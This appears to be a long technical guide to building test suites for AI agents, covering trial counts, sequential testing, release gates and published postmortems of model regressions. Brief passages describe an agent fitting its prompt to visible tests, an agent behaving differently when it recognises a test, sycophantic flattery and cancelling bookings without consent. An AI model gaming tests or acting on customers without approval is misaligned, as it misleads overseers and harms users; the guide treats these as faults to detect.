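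A team can instead require stronger evidence from each test. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests to set the p-value threshold for the most suspicious result. For 200 tests and a 5% rate, that threshold is 0.025%, so an agent that normally passes 99% of the time would have to fail at least three of eight trials to raise an alarm. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but if the agent's success rate on one test falls to 80%, the suite will miss the drop about four times in five.

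Rerunning only the failed tests takes fewer trials. If the team counts a test as failed only when it fails twice, 98% of healthy builds pass, and each build needs about two extra trials. But the chance of detecting a new fault that makes the agent fail half the time drops from 50% to 25%. For a rule such as asking before cancelling, the team should read the trace of the first failure even if the second trial passes.

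### How many trials a regression takes to find

Suppose the airline agent's success rate has been 90%, and the team wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80% and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the earlier success rate is well established, about 100 trials are enough.

With 100 trials, the typical random error (the standard error) is 3 points for an agent at 90% and 4 points for one at 80%. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors, or about 5 points, below 90%. To catch 90% of real falls to 80%, it has to be 1.28 standard errors, also about 5 points, above 80%. Both put the threshold at about 85%, so 100 trials are just enough to separate the two rates.

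If the team instead runs the old and new versions side by side, both results are noisy. The number of trials for each version is:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 90% and 80%, this gives 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 214 trials per version. Smaller falls need many more:

| Fall in success rate | Trials against a fixed baseline | Trials per version, comparing two |
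|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 30 | 65 |
| 90% to 80% | about 100 | about 214 |
| 90% to 85% | about 360 | about 745 |

If the team monitors the average success rate over 50 tasks, it can spread the 214 trials across all of them. Detecting the same fall on each task separately would take 214 trials per task, or 10,700 for each version.

The cost depends heavily on the model. According to OpenRouter's figures from 3 December 2026, an airline task costs on average $0.39 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with GLM 5.3 Flash, so 214 trials cost about $83 with the former and $2 with the latter. Harder tasks cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating that evaluation eight times would cost $320,000.

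### Many trials on few tasks

Running one task 40 times shows how reliably the agent handles that task, but gives little evidence of how it will handle the next customer's request. Suppose the airline runs ten tasks 40 times each, and the agent always passes nine of them and always fails the tenth. It passes 360 of 400 trials, or 90%. If all 400 trials were independent evidence about new tasks, the standard error would be 1.5 points. But the trials cover only ten tasks, so the standard error is closer to 10 points.

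Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *n* tasks and *T* trials of each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = (variance between tasks) / *n* + (variance between trials of the same task) / *nT*

Running more trials per task reduces only the error from differences between trials, while adding tasks also reduces the error from differences between tasks. If differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between trials, 400 trials spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 trials spread over ten tasks. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats every trial as independent, which would give the same standard error for both plans.

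The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and task difficulty. At an ICC of 0.6, eight trials of one task provide roughly as much information about new tasks as single trials of 1.5 different tasks.

Repeating the same tasks is more useful for finding regressions, because the old and new versions face the same difficulties and the team can concentrate on the tasks whose results changed. In the earlier example, the score fell from 84% to 78% on 50 tasks because five tasks started failing and two started passing. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the seven would be for the worse 23% of the time, so a single run of the 50 tasks provides little evidence of a regression. McNemar's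 test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such comparisons, is based on this reasoning.

A team may also want to choose between several prompts or harnesses by running them all on one task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for how many runs this takes. If *r* is the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the versions, each version needs 4(1 − *r*)/*r* runs to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard. That is four runs when *r* is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.2.

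### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the results after every trial and stops once they are clear enough. AgentAssay uses a classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. To distinguish a 90% agent from an 80% agent, it keeps a running number that starts at 1:

- After a pass, multiply by 0.8/0.9, because a pass is slightly less likely from the worse agent.
- After a failure, multiply by 0.2/0.1, or 2, because the worse agent fails twice as often.
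- If the number reaches 18, report a regression. If it falls to 0.105, report that the agent is fine.

Five failures in a row are enough to report a regression, and 20 passes in a row are enough to rule one out. If the agent's true pass rate is either 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 trials on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test. If the true rate is about 85%, it takes around 80 on average and sometimes well over 100, so a team needs a maximum number of trials and a plan for inconclusive results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, also finds that the savings depend on difficulty.

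The stopping rule matters because an ordinary significance test is valid for only one look at the data. If a team repeats the test after every trial and stops at the first alarming result, it will raise false alarms far more often than the test's stated error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses "e-values" to avoid this problem. The running number above is a simple example. For an unchanged 90% agent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the number does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it.

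*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach in which testing stops once the estimate is precise enough. The method requires the test items to run in random order and the model to stay the same throughout. The first requirement is easy to break. If the airline's easy tasks run first, the agent may pass before it reaches a difficult one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can vary between runs, and that the team has to decide before testing starts what size of difference matters.

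### Reusing traces and comparing more of them

Reusing stored traces can save money without requiring a new statistical method. If the old version of the agent has 1,000 trials on record, the team needs about 115 new trials to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, instead of 214 trials of each version. This works only if the tasks, tools and simulated customer haven't changed. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version number and saves the files agents produce, so its maintainers can regrade old trials when they correct a grader.

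The airline could likewise run a new check for missing confirmations on last month's traces at almost no cost. But old traces can't show how the agent will behave with a new prompt, so finding a regression always takes some new runs.

Dropping uninformative tasks saves less for agent benchmarks than for simpler tests. Hugging Face reports that researchers have shrunk question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best factor is 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that past agents passed 30–70% of the time. That method is for ranking models and would be a poor way to trim a regression suite, because it discards tasks the agent has always passed and should continue to pass.

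A pass or fail result also leaves out most of what happened in a trial. AgentAssay turns each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test, Hotelling's *T*², then checks whether the average fingerprint has changed between versions. This could reveal that the airline agent has stopped reading reservations before it cancels them, even if every test still passes. The fingerprint would also change if the team fixed the agent so that it asks for confirmation, so a change is a reason to read some traces but shouldn't count as a failure.

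### AgentAssay's experiment

Bhardwaj tested these methods in 7,605 trials with five models and three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The comparison of methods used four of the models. Sequential testing needed 22 trials per check instead of a fixed 100, a 78% saving. Fingerprints detected a change in 86% of checks, while pass rates detected none.

Neither result shows how well the methods find regressions, because the experiment didn't include any. The agents passed every trial. A sequential test always stops at the same point when every trial passes, so the test's settings determined the figure of 22 trials, which is why it never varied. The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails, as in the example above, where it is about half. The 86% is also hard to interpret, because without a known regression there is no way to tell whether the fingerprints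 detected real changes or raised false alarms.

The paper reports a 100% saving for the full system, which ran no new trials. By the paper's own reasoning, a check without new trials can't test a new version. The paper's trials were also small, averaging 106 to 561 tokens and costing at most a third of a cent. By comparison, GPT-5.1 uses about 34,000 tokens on an airline task.

### Splitting $100 between the two kinds of test

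Suppose the airline can spend $100 on testing each new version of an agent that uses GPT-5.1. An end-to-end trial costs $0.39. Assume a behavioural trial costs about a tenth as much, $0.04, because it needs only a few model calls. The team has 50 end-to-end tasks and ten behavioural tests. In earlier runs, the agent succeeded 90% of the time on the end-to-end suite and on each behavioural test.

The table shows the fall that each share of the money can detect, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection as before:

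| End-to-end / behavioural | End-to-end trials | Detectable fall in overall success | Trials per behavioural test | Detectable fall on one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 / $10 | 230 | 90% to 84% | 25 | 90% to 66% |
| $50 / $50 | 128 | 90% to 81% | 125 | 90% to 81% |
| $10 / $90 | 25 | 90% to 66% | 225 | 90% to 84% |

Suppose a new prompt makes the agent mishandle customers who have already flown part of their trip. Its success rate in those cases falls from 90% to 50%, but they make up only five of the 50 end-to-end tasks, so the overall rate falls by four points, to 86%. The end-to-end trials in the first row, which cost $90, would catch this about 60% of the time. A behavioural test of the rule for these customers, with 25 trials costing $1 altogether, would catch it almost every time.

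Now suppose the agent starts losing the customer's card number between one booking and the next, and overall success falls to 80%. The behavioural tests all begin with the correct history, so they still pass. The 230 end-to-end trials in the first row would almost certainly reveal the problem, while the 25 in the last row would reveal it only 38% of the time. Those 25 trials would also leave at least half of the 50 tasks untested.

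The first row is the best choice here because $10 of behavioural trials is enough for a useful check of all ten rules. If one rule matters much more than the others, the team could move another $10 to it and run its test 275 times.

The team would make eleven comparisons, one for the end-to-end suite and one for each behavioural test. At a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a healthy version would trigger at least one alarm 43% of the time if the comparisons are independent. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate to 5% makes each comparison less sensitive. In the first row, the detectable fall would then be from 90% to 82% for the whole suite and from 90% to about 57% for a single behavioural test. The behavioural test would still be sensitive enough to catch the fault with partly flown trips.

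## Assembling the suite: which tests run when, and which can block a release

The $100 budget above pays for testing one release. Developers may change the agent hundreds of times between releases, and few teams can afford to run every test each time. Teams have to decide which tests to run after which changes, and which test failures should block a change from shipping (a rule called a release gate).

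### Layers and schedules

Most published schedules run cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. A developer usually proposes a change as a pull request, and an automated system called continuous integration (CI) tests it before it joins the main code. Tests with a mocked model are cheap and repeatable, so they belong in CI on every pull request. Block also records real sessions with outside tools and replays them, so its tests don't fail when an outside server changes. The team has to renew the recordings now and then, or the tests will keep passing even after the real tool has changed.

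These tests can all pass while the agent fails. *Building an internal agent* describes a project that already ran a style checker, a type checker and unit tests on every pull request. Its developers added end-to-end tests because a prompt can work badly even when all the code is correct.

Behavioural tests can run on every change that might affect the model's decisions, or every night. End-to-end tests can wait until a release or a change of model. A team that releases only a few times a year should also run end-to-end tests weekly, or it may have to search months of changes for the cause of a failure.

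Badagi and colleagues recommend a similar schedule, with every prompt's tests run daily. Companies that host models sometimes update them without announcement, and tests that run only when the code changes would miss the effect.

A new model counts as a release, so it requires every test at every layer. If the team wants to rewrite the prompt for the new model, it should first test the new model with the old prompt. If an airline changes both at once and its agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, it won't know which change to undo.

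### Five seconds or overnight

Google and Red Hat appear to disagree about how often a team can run behavioural tests. Mullen and Gunderman show a command that runs a local behavioural suite "in under 5 seconds". Red Hat calls such tests "too slow and too expensive" to gate each pull request and runs them nightly.

Both can be right, because the time and cost depend on the number of trials. Suppose each trial makes two model calls of two seconds each and costs $0.04, as before:

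| Suite | Live model calls | One trial at a time | Twenty at a time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test, 1 trial | 2 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | $0.04 |
| 20 tests, 1 trial each | 40 | 80 seconds | 4 seconds | $0.80 |
| 10 tests, 3 trials each | 60 | 2 minutes | 8 seconds | $1.20 |
| 50 tests, 8 trials each | 800 | 27 minutes | 80 seconds | $16 |

Five seconds is realistic for one test, or for twenty run in parallel with one trial each. The command Google shows has no option for running tests in parallel, and Google's example test needs at least two model calls, one to request the web search and one to write the answer. The five-second claim therefore fits a suite of one or two tests when run with the command as shown.

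The last row uses Red Hat's default of eight runs per query. Running trials in parallel mostly solves the time problem, if the model's provider allows that many requests at once, but it doesn't reduce the cost. At 40 pull requests a day, running this suite on each one would cost $640 a day, compared with $16 for one nightly run. The airline should test the model it uses in production, even if a cheaper one is available. If its production model were as cheap as GLM 5.3 Flash, each run would cost about 40 cents, which would mostly remove the cost objection.

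A small suite can run on pull requests. *Eval as CI* (Bob, 2026) describes one for gptme, an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Its three short tasks, such as finding the 100th prime number, take under 90 seconds in parallel and cost two to five cents with Claude Haiku 4.5. The results appear as a comment on the pull request and don't block it. Bob plans to make the tests mandatory after 30 days if fewer than 10% of alarms are false.

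A test qualifies for Bob's suite if the current agent passes it at least 85% of the time. That threshold is too low for a mandatory check, because an agent that passes each of three tests 85% of the time would pass all three only 61% of the time. For fewer than 10% of good changes to fail, each of the three tests needs a pass rate of about 97%.

Teams can also save money by skipping tests for changes that are unlikely to affect behaviour. Bob's suite runs only when a change touches code such as the prompts, tools or model settings. LangChain tags its tests by category, so a developer working on file handling can run only the relevant ones. These filters rely on developers to predict what a change will affect. For example, a developer might shorten the stored conversation to save tokens and remove the customer's earlier refusal from the agent's context. A filter that checks only for changes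 to prompts and tools would skip the tests, so the team still needs to run the full suite nightly.

### Gemini CLI's three policies

Google's Gemini CLI project gives each behavioural test one of three labels: `ALWAYS_PASSES`, `USUALLY_PASSES` or `USUALLY_FAILS`. According to Gemini CLI's guide, new tests start as `USUALLY_PASSES`, and developers promote them once nightly results show they are stable. Only `ALWAYS_PASSES` tests can block a pull request. `USUALLY_FAILS` suits behaviour the agent can't yet manage reliably.

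*ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed* (gundermanc, 2026) describes a case where this gate caught a real fault. In March 2026, failing behavioural tests were blocking CI. Gunderman temporarily removed the block, investigated, and found and fixed a regression. He then made the tests mandatory again, but only for changes to prompts, tools or the tests themselves, so that a future failure would hold up fewer people.

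Promotion requires a lot of evidence, but the guide doesn't specify how many nights a test must pass. A test that passes 30 nights in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%. It takes about 300 consecutive passes to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, which a test run ten times a night could reach in a month.

Developers can also demote a test. Mullen (NTaylorMullen) moved one from `ALWAYS_PASSES` to `USUALLY_PASSES` because the agent's behaviour varied between runs. The aim was to reduce noise in CI while still using the test to measure quality. In February 2026, *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability* (jerop, 2026) did the same for every test of the agent's memory tool.

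That pull request was holding up a new planning workflow for the agent. The pull request gives no pass rates, so the tests may always have been unreliable, or the agent may have become worse at saving memories. A team should find out which before it demotes a test, because a demoted test can no longer block a release in either case.

Demoting a test that checks a mandatory rule is usually the wrong response. If the airline agent cancels without asking in one trial out of ten, and the traces show that the grader is right, the test is working and the agent needs fixing.

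### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic classifies tests by purpose. Capability tests measure whether the agent can do tasks that are currently difficult for it, which gives developers something to improve. Their pass rate should start low. Regression tests check that the agent can still do what it did before, so developers can tell when an improvement has broken something else. Their pass rate should stay near 100%. Descript, which makes a video editor, regularly runs a separate suite for each purpose.

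Capability tests become regression tests as the agent improves. Suppose the airline wants its agent to handle a customer who cancels one trip, rebooks another and adds a bag. The agent passes 30% of trials at first, and the developers use the failed traces to improve the prompt and tools. Once the agent passes nearly every trial, they move the task to the regression suite and write a harder one to replace it.

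The team should confirm a task's high pass rate with new trials before moving it to the regression suite. If the team runs 20 hard tasks three times each and promotes every task that passes all three trials, some will have passed by luck. An agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time will pass three trials in a row about a third of the time, and once promoted, that task would cause false alarms.

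A low capability score shouldn't block a release, because the agent has never been able to do those tasks reliably. Capability tests are more useful when a new model appears. Anthropic builds some features that work only passably today, hoping that later models will do them well, and running the capability tests on each new model shows which features now work well. According to Anthropic, teams with tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them spend weeks checking it.

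### What can block a change

Mullen and Gunderman recommend against blocking pull requests on single runs of behavioural tests, because the results are noisy. They would run the tests in batches and watch the overall pass rate over time. In March, however, Gunderman made some behavioural tests mandatory, which seems to conflict with this advice. The two practices can coexist if only the most stable tests block changes and the team watches the others for trends.

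A team should track both the overall pass rate and the results of each test. gundermanc (2026) added the overall rate to Gemini CLI's table of nightly results to make regressions easier to spot, but an overall rate can hide the failure of a single test. If a suite has 40 tests and the agent starts failing one of them every time, the overall rate falls by only 2.5 points, which could easily be noise. Badagi and colleagues suggest flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week.

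Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy* requires the unit tests, build and end-to-end software tests to all pass before a full release. Maintainers must then use a preview version for at least a week, and a release manager works through manual checks, such as logging in and asking the agent to create a file. The requirement for the model's behaviour is looser, as the release manager only has to confirm that the latest evaluation is within the usual range.

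AWS recommends a stricter approach, in which a failure at any layer blocks deployment. This is sensible for tests with fixed answers. For tests that call a live model, it works only if "failure" means missing a threshold that allows for random variation. Otherwise, a working agent will often fail at least one test in a large suite.

Somebody also needs the authority to override a gate when the test is wrong or a fix is urgent. Gunderman's case is a good model because he investigated the failure and restored the gate.

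### Averages and hard requirements

Anthropic lists three ways to combine the graders of a single task: require a weighted score to reach a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two. A team can combine its test results in the same ways to decide whether to release an agent.

Suppose the airline is considering a new prompt that makes its agent quicker. The figures and weights here are invented:

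| Result | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end tasks passed | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Asks before cancelling | 20% | 100% (25 of 25) | 80% (20 of 25) |
| Conversations within the target length | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| Weighted average | | 90.0% | 92.6% |

The new version cancelled without asking in five of 25 trials, but if the airline requires only an average of 90%, it still ships and looks better than the old one. The end-to-end tests didn't reveal the problem because their simulated customers would have agreed anyway, and skipping the question made the conversations shorter. With the other scores unchanged, the agent could ask before cancelling only 67% of the time and still average 90%.

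Suppose the airline also requires at least 23 correct trials out of 25 on the confirmation test. The new version fails, and its other scores can't make up for that. The developers can keep the rest of the new prompt, restore the instruction to ask, and test again.

Badagi and colleagues wouldn't deploy a system that answers questions from retrieved documents if too many of its statements lack support in those documents, however well it scores on other measures.

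A worked example from Anthropic's training material for Claude Code, its coding agent, applies the same principle to a single task. An insurer asks the agent to add logging to a service that reports the status of claims. Five checks follow, including one that the tests pass and one that no response text appears in the logs. Somebody then shortens the agent's standing instructions, deleting a line that forbids logging full responses.

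The agent now logs a customer's name and phone number. An existing privacy check misses this because it looks only for fields labelled as personal, and these details are in a free-text note. Four of the five checks pass, which would average 80%, but the fifth fails and blocks the change.

That suite requires every task to pass, although Anthropic says a team with 20 to 50 tasks may set a lower threshold. A lower threshold reduces false alarms but brings back the averaging problem. With 20 tasks and a 95% threshold, one can fail, so the change that exposed the phone number would pass the suite. It would be safer to still require the privacy check to pass and lower the threshold only for the other checks.

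Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is therefore useful for measuring progress on capability tests, but a release gate for a mandatory rule shouldn't use it.

Having too many hard requirements is a nuisance. In AgentPex's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept breaking a message-format rule. Making that rule a hard requirement would have blocked the agent's release over something most customers wouldn't notice. The airline should reserve hard requirements for rules whose violation would cost money or harm a customer.

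Even then, a requirement of 23 out of 25 allows the agent to break the rule occasionally. Where possible, the airline should enforce such rules in code. For example, the harness could block `cancel_reservation` until the customer presses a button to approve that cancellation. A test with a mocked model could then confirm that the harness blocks an unapproved call, with the same result every time. The behavioural test would still check whether the agent explains the cancellation properly, but it would no longer be the only safeguard.

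### A suite for the airline agent

This invented suite applies these ideas to an agent that uses GPT-5.1 and normally passes 90% of its end-to-end trials. Two of the ten mandatory rules are to ask before cancelling and to transfer customers who have already flown part of the trip.

| Layer | Tests | Trials each | Threshold | Schedule | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked model | 150 | 1 | All pass; blocks the change | Every change | Author of the change |
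| Mandatory rules, quick check | 10 | 3 | At least 2 of 3 on each; blocks the change | Changes to the prompt, policy, tools, model or conversation handling | Author of the change |
| Mandatory rules, full check | 10 | 25 | At least 23 of 25 on each; blocks the release | Nightly, and on the release version | Engineer on duty |
| Other behaviour | 30 | 3 | None; flag a fall over a week | Nightly | Agent team, weekly |
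| End-to-end regression | 50 | 4 | At least 173 of 200; blocks the release | Before a release or a change of model | Release manager |
| End-to-end capability | 20 | 3 | None | Monthly, and for each new model | Product team |

The quick check reliably detects only large changes. If a new prompt makes the agent ask before cancelling only 10% of the time, the quick check blocks the prompt in 97% of cases. If the agent still asks 80% of the time, the quick check blocks the prompt in only about 10% of cases, while the full check detects the problem on about 90% of nights. If the agent follows each rule 99% of the time, the full check raises a false alarm about one night in fifty.

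The end-to-end threshold is low enough that an unchanged agent will fail it less than 5% of the time. The team should also check the traces from these 200 trials for violations of the mandatory rules, to catch corrupt successes.

At the earlier prices, the quick check costs $1.20, a full night's tests cost $13.60 and the end-to-end regression tests cost $78. A month with 100 relevant changes, 30 nights, four releases and one capability run costs about $860, excluding judge models and any extra nightly tests on release versions. If the team instead ran the nightly and end-to-end regression tests on each of 400 changes, it would spend more than $36,000.

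Red Hat suggests setting thresholds 5–10% below the target at first and tightening them as the agent stabilises. It gives 75% as a reasonable target for choosing the right tool in a new agent, and 90% in a mature one. That could work for the "other behaviour" row, but it would be a bad way to start with the mandatory rules, because an airline shouldn't launch an agent that cancels without asking a quarter of the time.

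### Diagnosis and upkeep

Tests at the higher layers are more realistic, but their failures are harder to trace to a cause. Badagi and colleagues recommend catching each fault at the lowest layer that can detect it. In their example, a travel agent completes fewer tasks after a model update, and tests at a lower layer show that the agent has started passing the wrong dates to a tool. The team can then correct a single prompt.

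If the airline's end-to-end score falls while its behavioural tests still pass, the team should read the failed traces and look for the first wrong decision in each. The team can turn that decision into a new behavioural test so that the next failure of the same kind will be easier to diagnose.

Behavioural tests need more upkeep than end-to-end tests when the tools change. Suppose the developers split `update_reservation_flights` into one tool for changing the date and another for changing the route. Any test that names the old tool will need editing, and so will any saved conversation that includes a call to it. An end-to-end test that compares databases doesn't depend on which tools the agent used, so it needs no changes. If the airline changes its cancellation policy, both kinds of test need new expected results.

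Red Hat leaves this upkeep to the agent's author. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests. It also encourages salespeople and customer-support managers to contribute tests. The airline's support staff probably know the cancellation rules and the customers' habits better than the engineers do. An engineer should still check that each new test can fail for the right reason.

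### Fitting the agent to its tests

LangChain warns against adding tests blindly, writing that "More evals ≠ better agents." Every test a team keeps affects how the agent behaves, because developers will change the agent to pass it. The team should therefore delete tests for behaviour it no longer cares about, even if the agent passes them.

Automation makes this problem worse. In Mullen and Gunderman's loop, a language model rewrites its own prompt until a failing test passes. Suppose the customer in that test says "my plans have changed". The model might add an instruction to ask for approval whenever a customer uses those words. The test would pass, but the agent would still cancel without asking when a customer said she was ill.

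LangChain's *Better Harness* describes this as a form of cheating that any system trained against visible tests is likely to find. LangChain tells its model not to overfit but says this doesn't fully work, so it also keeps some tests out of the loop and has people review the changes. The airline could write twenty versions of the cancellation request and give the loop only ten. If the new prompt passes nearly every trial on those ten but only 70% on the others, the loop has fitted the prompt to the wording of the tests.

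The reserved tests lose their value if developers keep adjusting the prompt in response to their results, because the prompt gradually fits those tests too. Developers can write replacements from new customer conversations. The agent also shouldn't be able to read the tests while it works. Anthropic's sample setup deletes the test files from the coding agent's copy of the project and grades the result with a copy of those files saved before the run.

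NVIDIA gives a small example of checking a fix against a wider set of tests. Its agent failed all three tests of reading files, then passed all three after the developers added a component that handles incomplete reads. They then ran the whole benchmark several times, and the average number of tests passed rose from 94 to 96 out of 127. If the three repaired tests are among the 127, the agent passed about one fewer of the others on average. That drop could be noise or slight damage from the fix, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

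### When to begin

The companies give different advice about when to start testing. Anthropic recommends starting early, arguing that requirements turn naturally into tests at the beginning, whereas a team that waits has to work out from a running system what success was supposed to mean.

Mullen and Gunderman would wait to add tests until a coding agent is good enough for its developers to use on its own code. Before that, they think developers learn more by following their instincts and trying things out. Red Hat recommends adding behavioural tests before release, but only once the tools and prompts have settled.

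The disagreement over when to start writing tests is smaller in practice than it looks. Anthropic says that Claude Code began with quick changes based on users' feedback, and that tests came later. It also reports that Bolt, a company whose agent builds apps, started writing tests when the agent was already widely used, and had a working test system three months later. These accounts show that a late start is possible, but neither compares similar teams that started at different times.

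Google's advice suits coding agents because their developers also use them and will notice many of the faults. An airline's engineers rarely need to cancel a trip, so they are less likely to notice faults in its agent, and a mistake with a real customer costs money. The airline also has a written policy before it has an agent, so it can write tests of the mandatory rules straight away. It can use database checks wherever possible so that the tests still work when the tools change. Tests that name particular tools or depend on long saved conversations can wait until the design settles.

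## Checking the suite against production

An agent can pass every layer of the airline's suite and still fail real customers, usually for one of these reasons:

- The tests don't resemble real requests. Every simulated customer cancels a whole booking, but real ones sometimes want to cancel for one passenger of two.
- No test checks the property that went wrong, such as whether the agent invents a reason when it refuses.
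- The test set-up differs from the live one. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.
- The agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of regressions that passed their own checks.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

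OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran first. They included fixed sets of prompts, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

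OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because a user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

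A behavioural test would probably have caught this. For example, a user could describe the same bad plan twice, once neutrally and once enthusiastically, and the model should raise the same objections both times. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of Claude's responses got worse in August and September 2025. One fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs, and a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third sometimes discarded the most likely next token, but only under certain server conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

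Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to a small group first. The evaluations didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The misrouting was harder to detect when it affected a smaller share of requests. Suppose a suite normally passes 90% of its trials and sends them through the same routing as users' requests. Even if every misrouted trial failed, misrouting 0.8% of them would lower the pass rate only to 89.3%. With the error rates used earlier, detecting that drop would take about 15,000 trials. Misrouting 16% would lower the pass rate to about 76%, and some 50 trials would be enough to detect it. A suite that bypassed the live routing would not detect the misrouting at either rate.

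Only tests of the live system could have caught the misrouting, and Anthropic said it would start continuously running evaluations on it. The stray characters are easier to detect because code can search responses for them, and Anthropic added such a check to its deployment process.

### Claude Code after an hour's break

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

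On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. In its tests, this had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, and Anthropic judged that worthwhile. Users disagreed, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had shown the drop in quality, but they couldn't show how much quality users would give up for speed.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour. The harness should have cleared Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier decisions. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

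A test with a mocked model could probably have caught it. After the break, every request included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The test could move the clock forward 61 minutes, send two messages, and check that the second request no longer contained that instruction. Running the existing end-to-end tests more often wouldn't have helped if none of them included a break.

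On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

Catching this before release would have required a larger and more varied end-to-end suite. Distinguishing an 87% success rate from 90% takes about 1,900 trials of each version, by the earlier formula. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to the prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public.

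### What each live check can show

In both of Anthropic's cases, users complained before its own checks revealed the cause, but the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. Other sources of evidence from live use have different gaps:

| Method | What it could show an airline | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cancellations have doubled since the release | Whether the customers agreed to them |
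| A/B test | Customers finish sooner with the new version and rate it higher | Whether it broke a rule they didn't know about |
| User reports | "It cancelled my trip before I said yes" | How often this happens |
| Trace review | The agent took "OK, how much would I get back?" as consent | Most rare failures, unless people read a great many traces |

Monitoring covers all traffic and finds problems quickly. OpenAI had enough evidence to act within two days of completing the GPT-4o release. But live conversations don't come with a correct answer, so the team has to use indirect signs of failure, such as customers who rebook the same flight within an hour of cancelling.

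An A/B test is the best of these methods for isolating the effect of a change, because both groups use the agent at the same time. Anthropic notes that a clear result can take days or weeks. The result can also favour a faulty version. If the new airline agent skips the confirmation, customers who wanted to cancel will finish sooner and may prefer it.

Software can help with trace review. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

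Privacy rules can restrict access to traces. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't reported. An airline should decide before launch who may read traces and which personal details to remove first.

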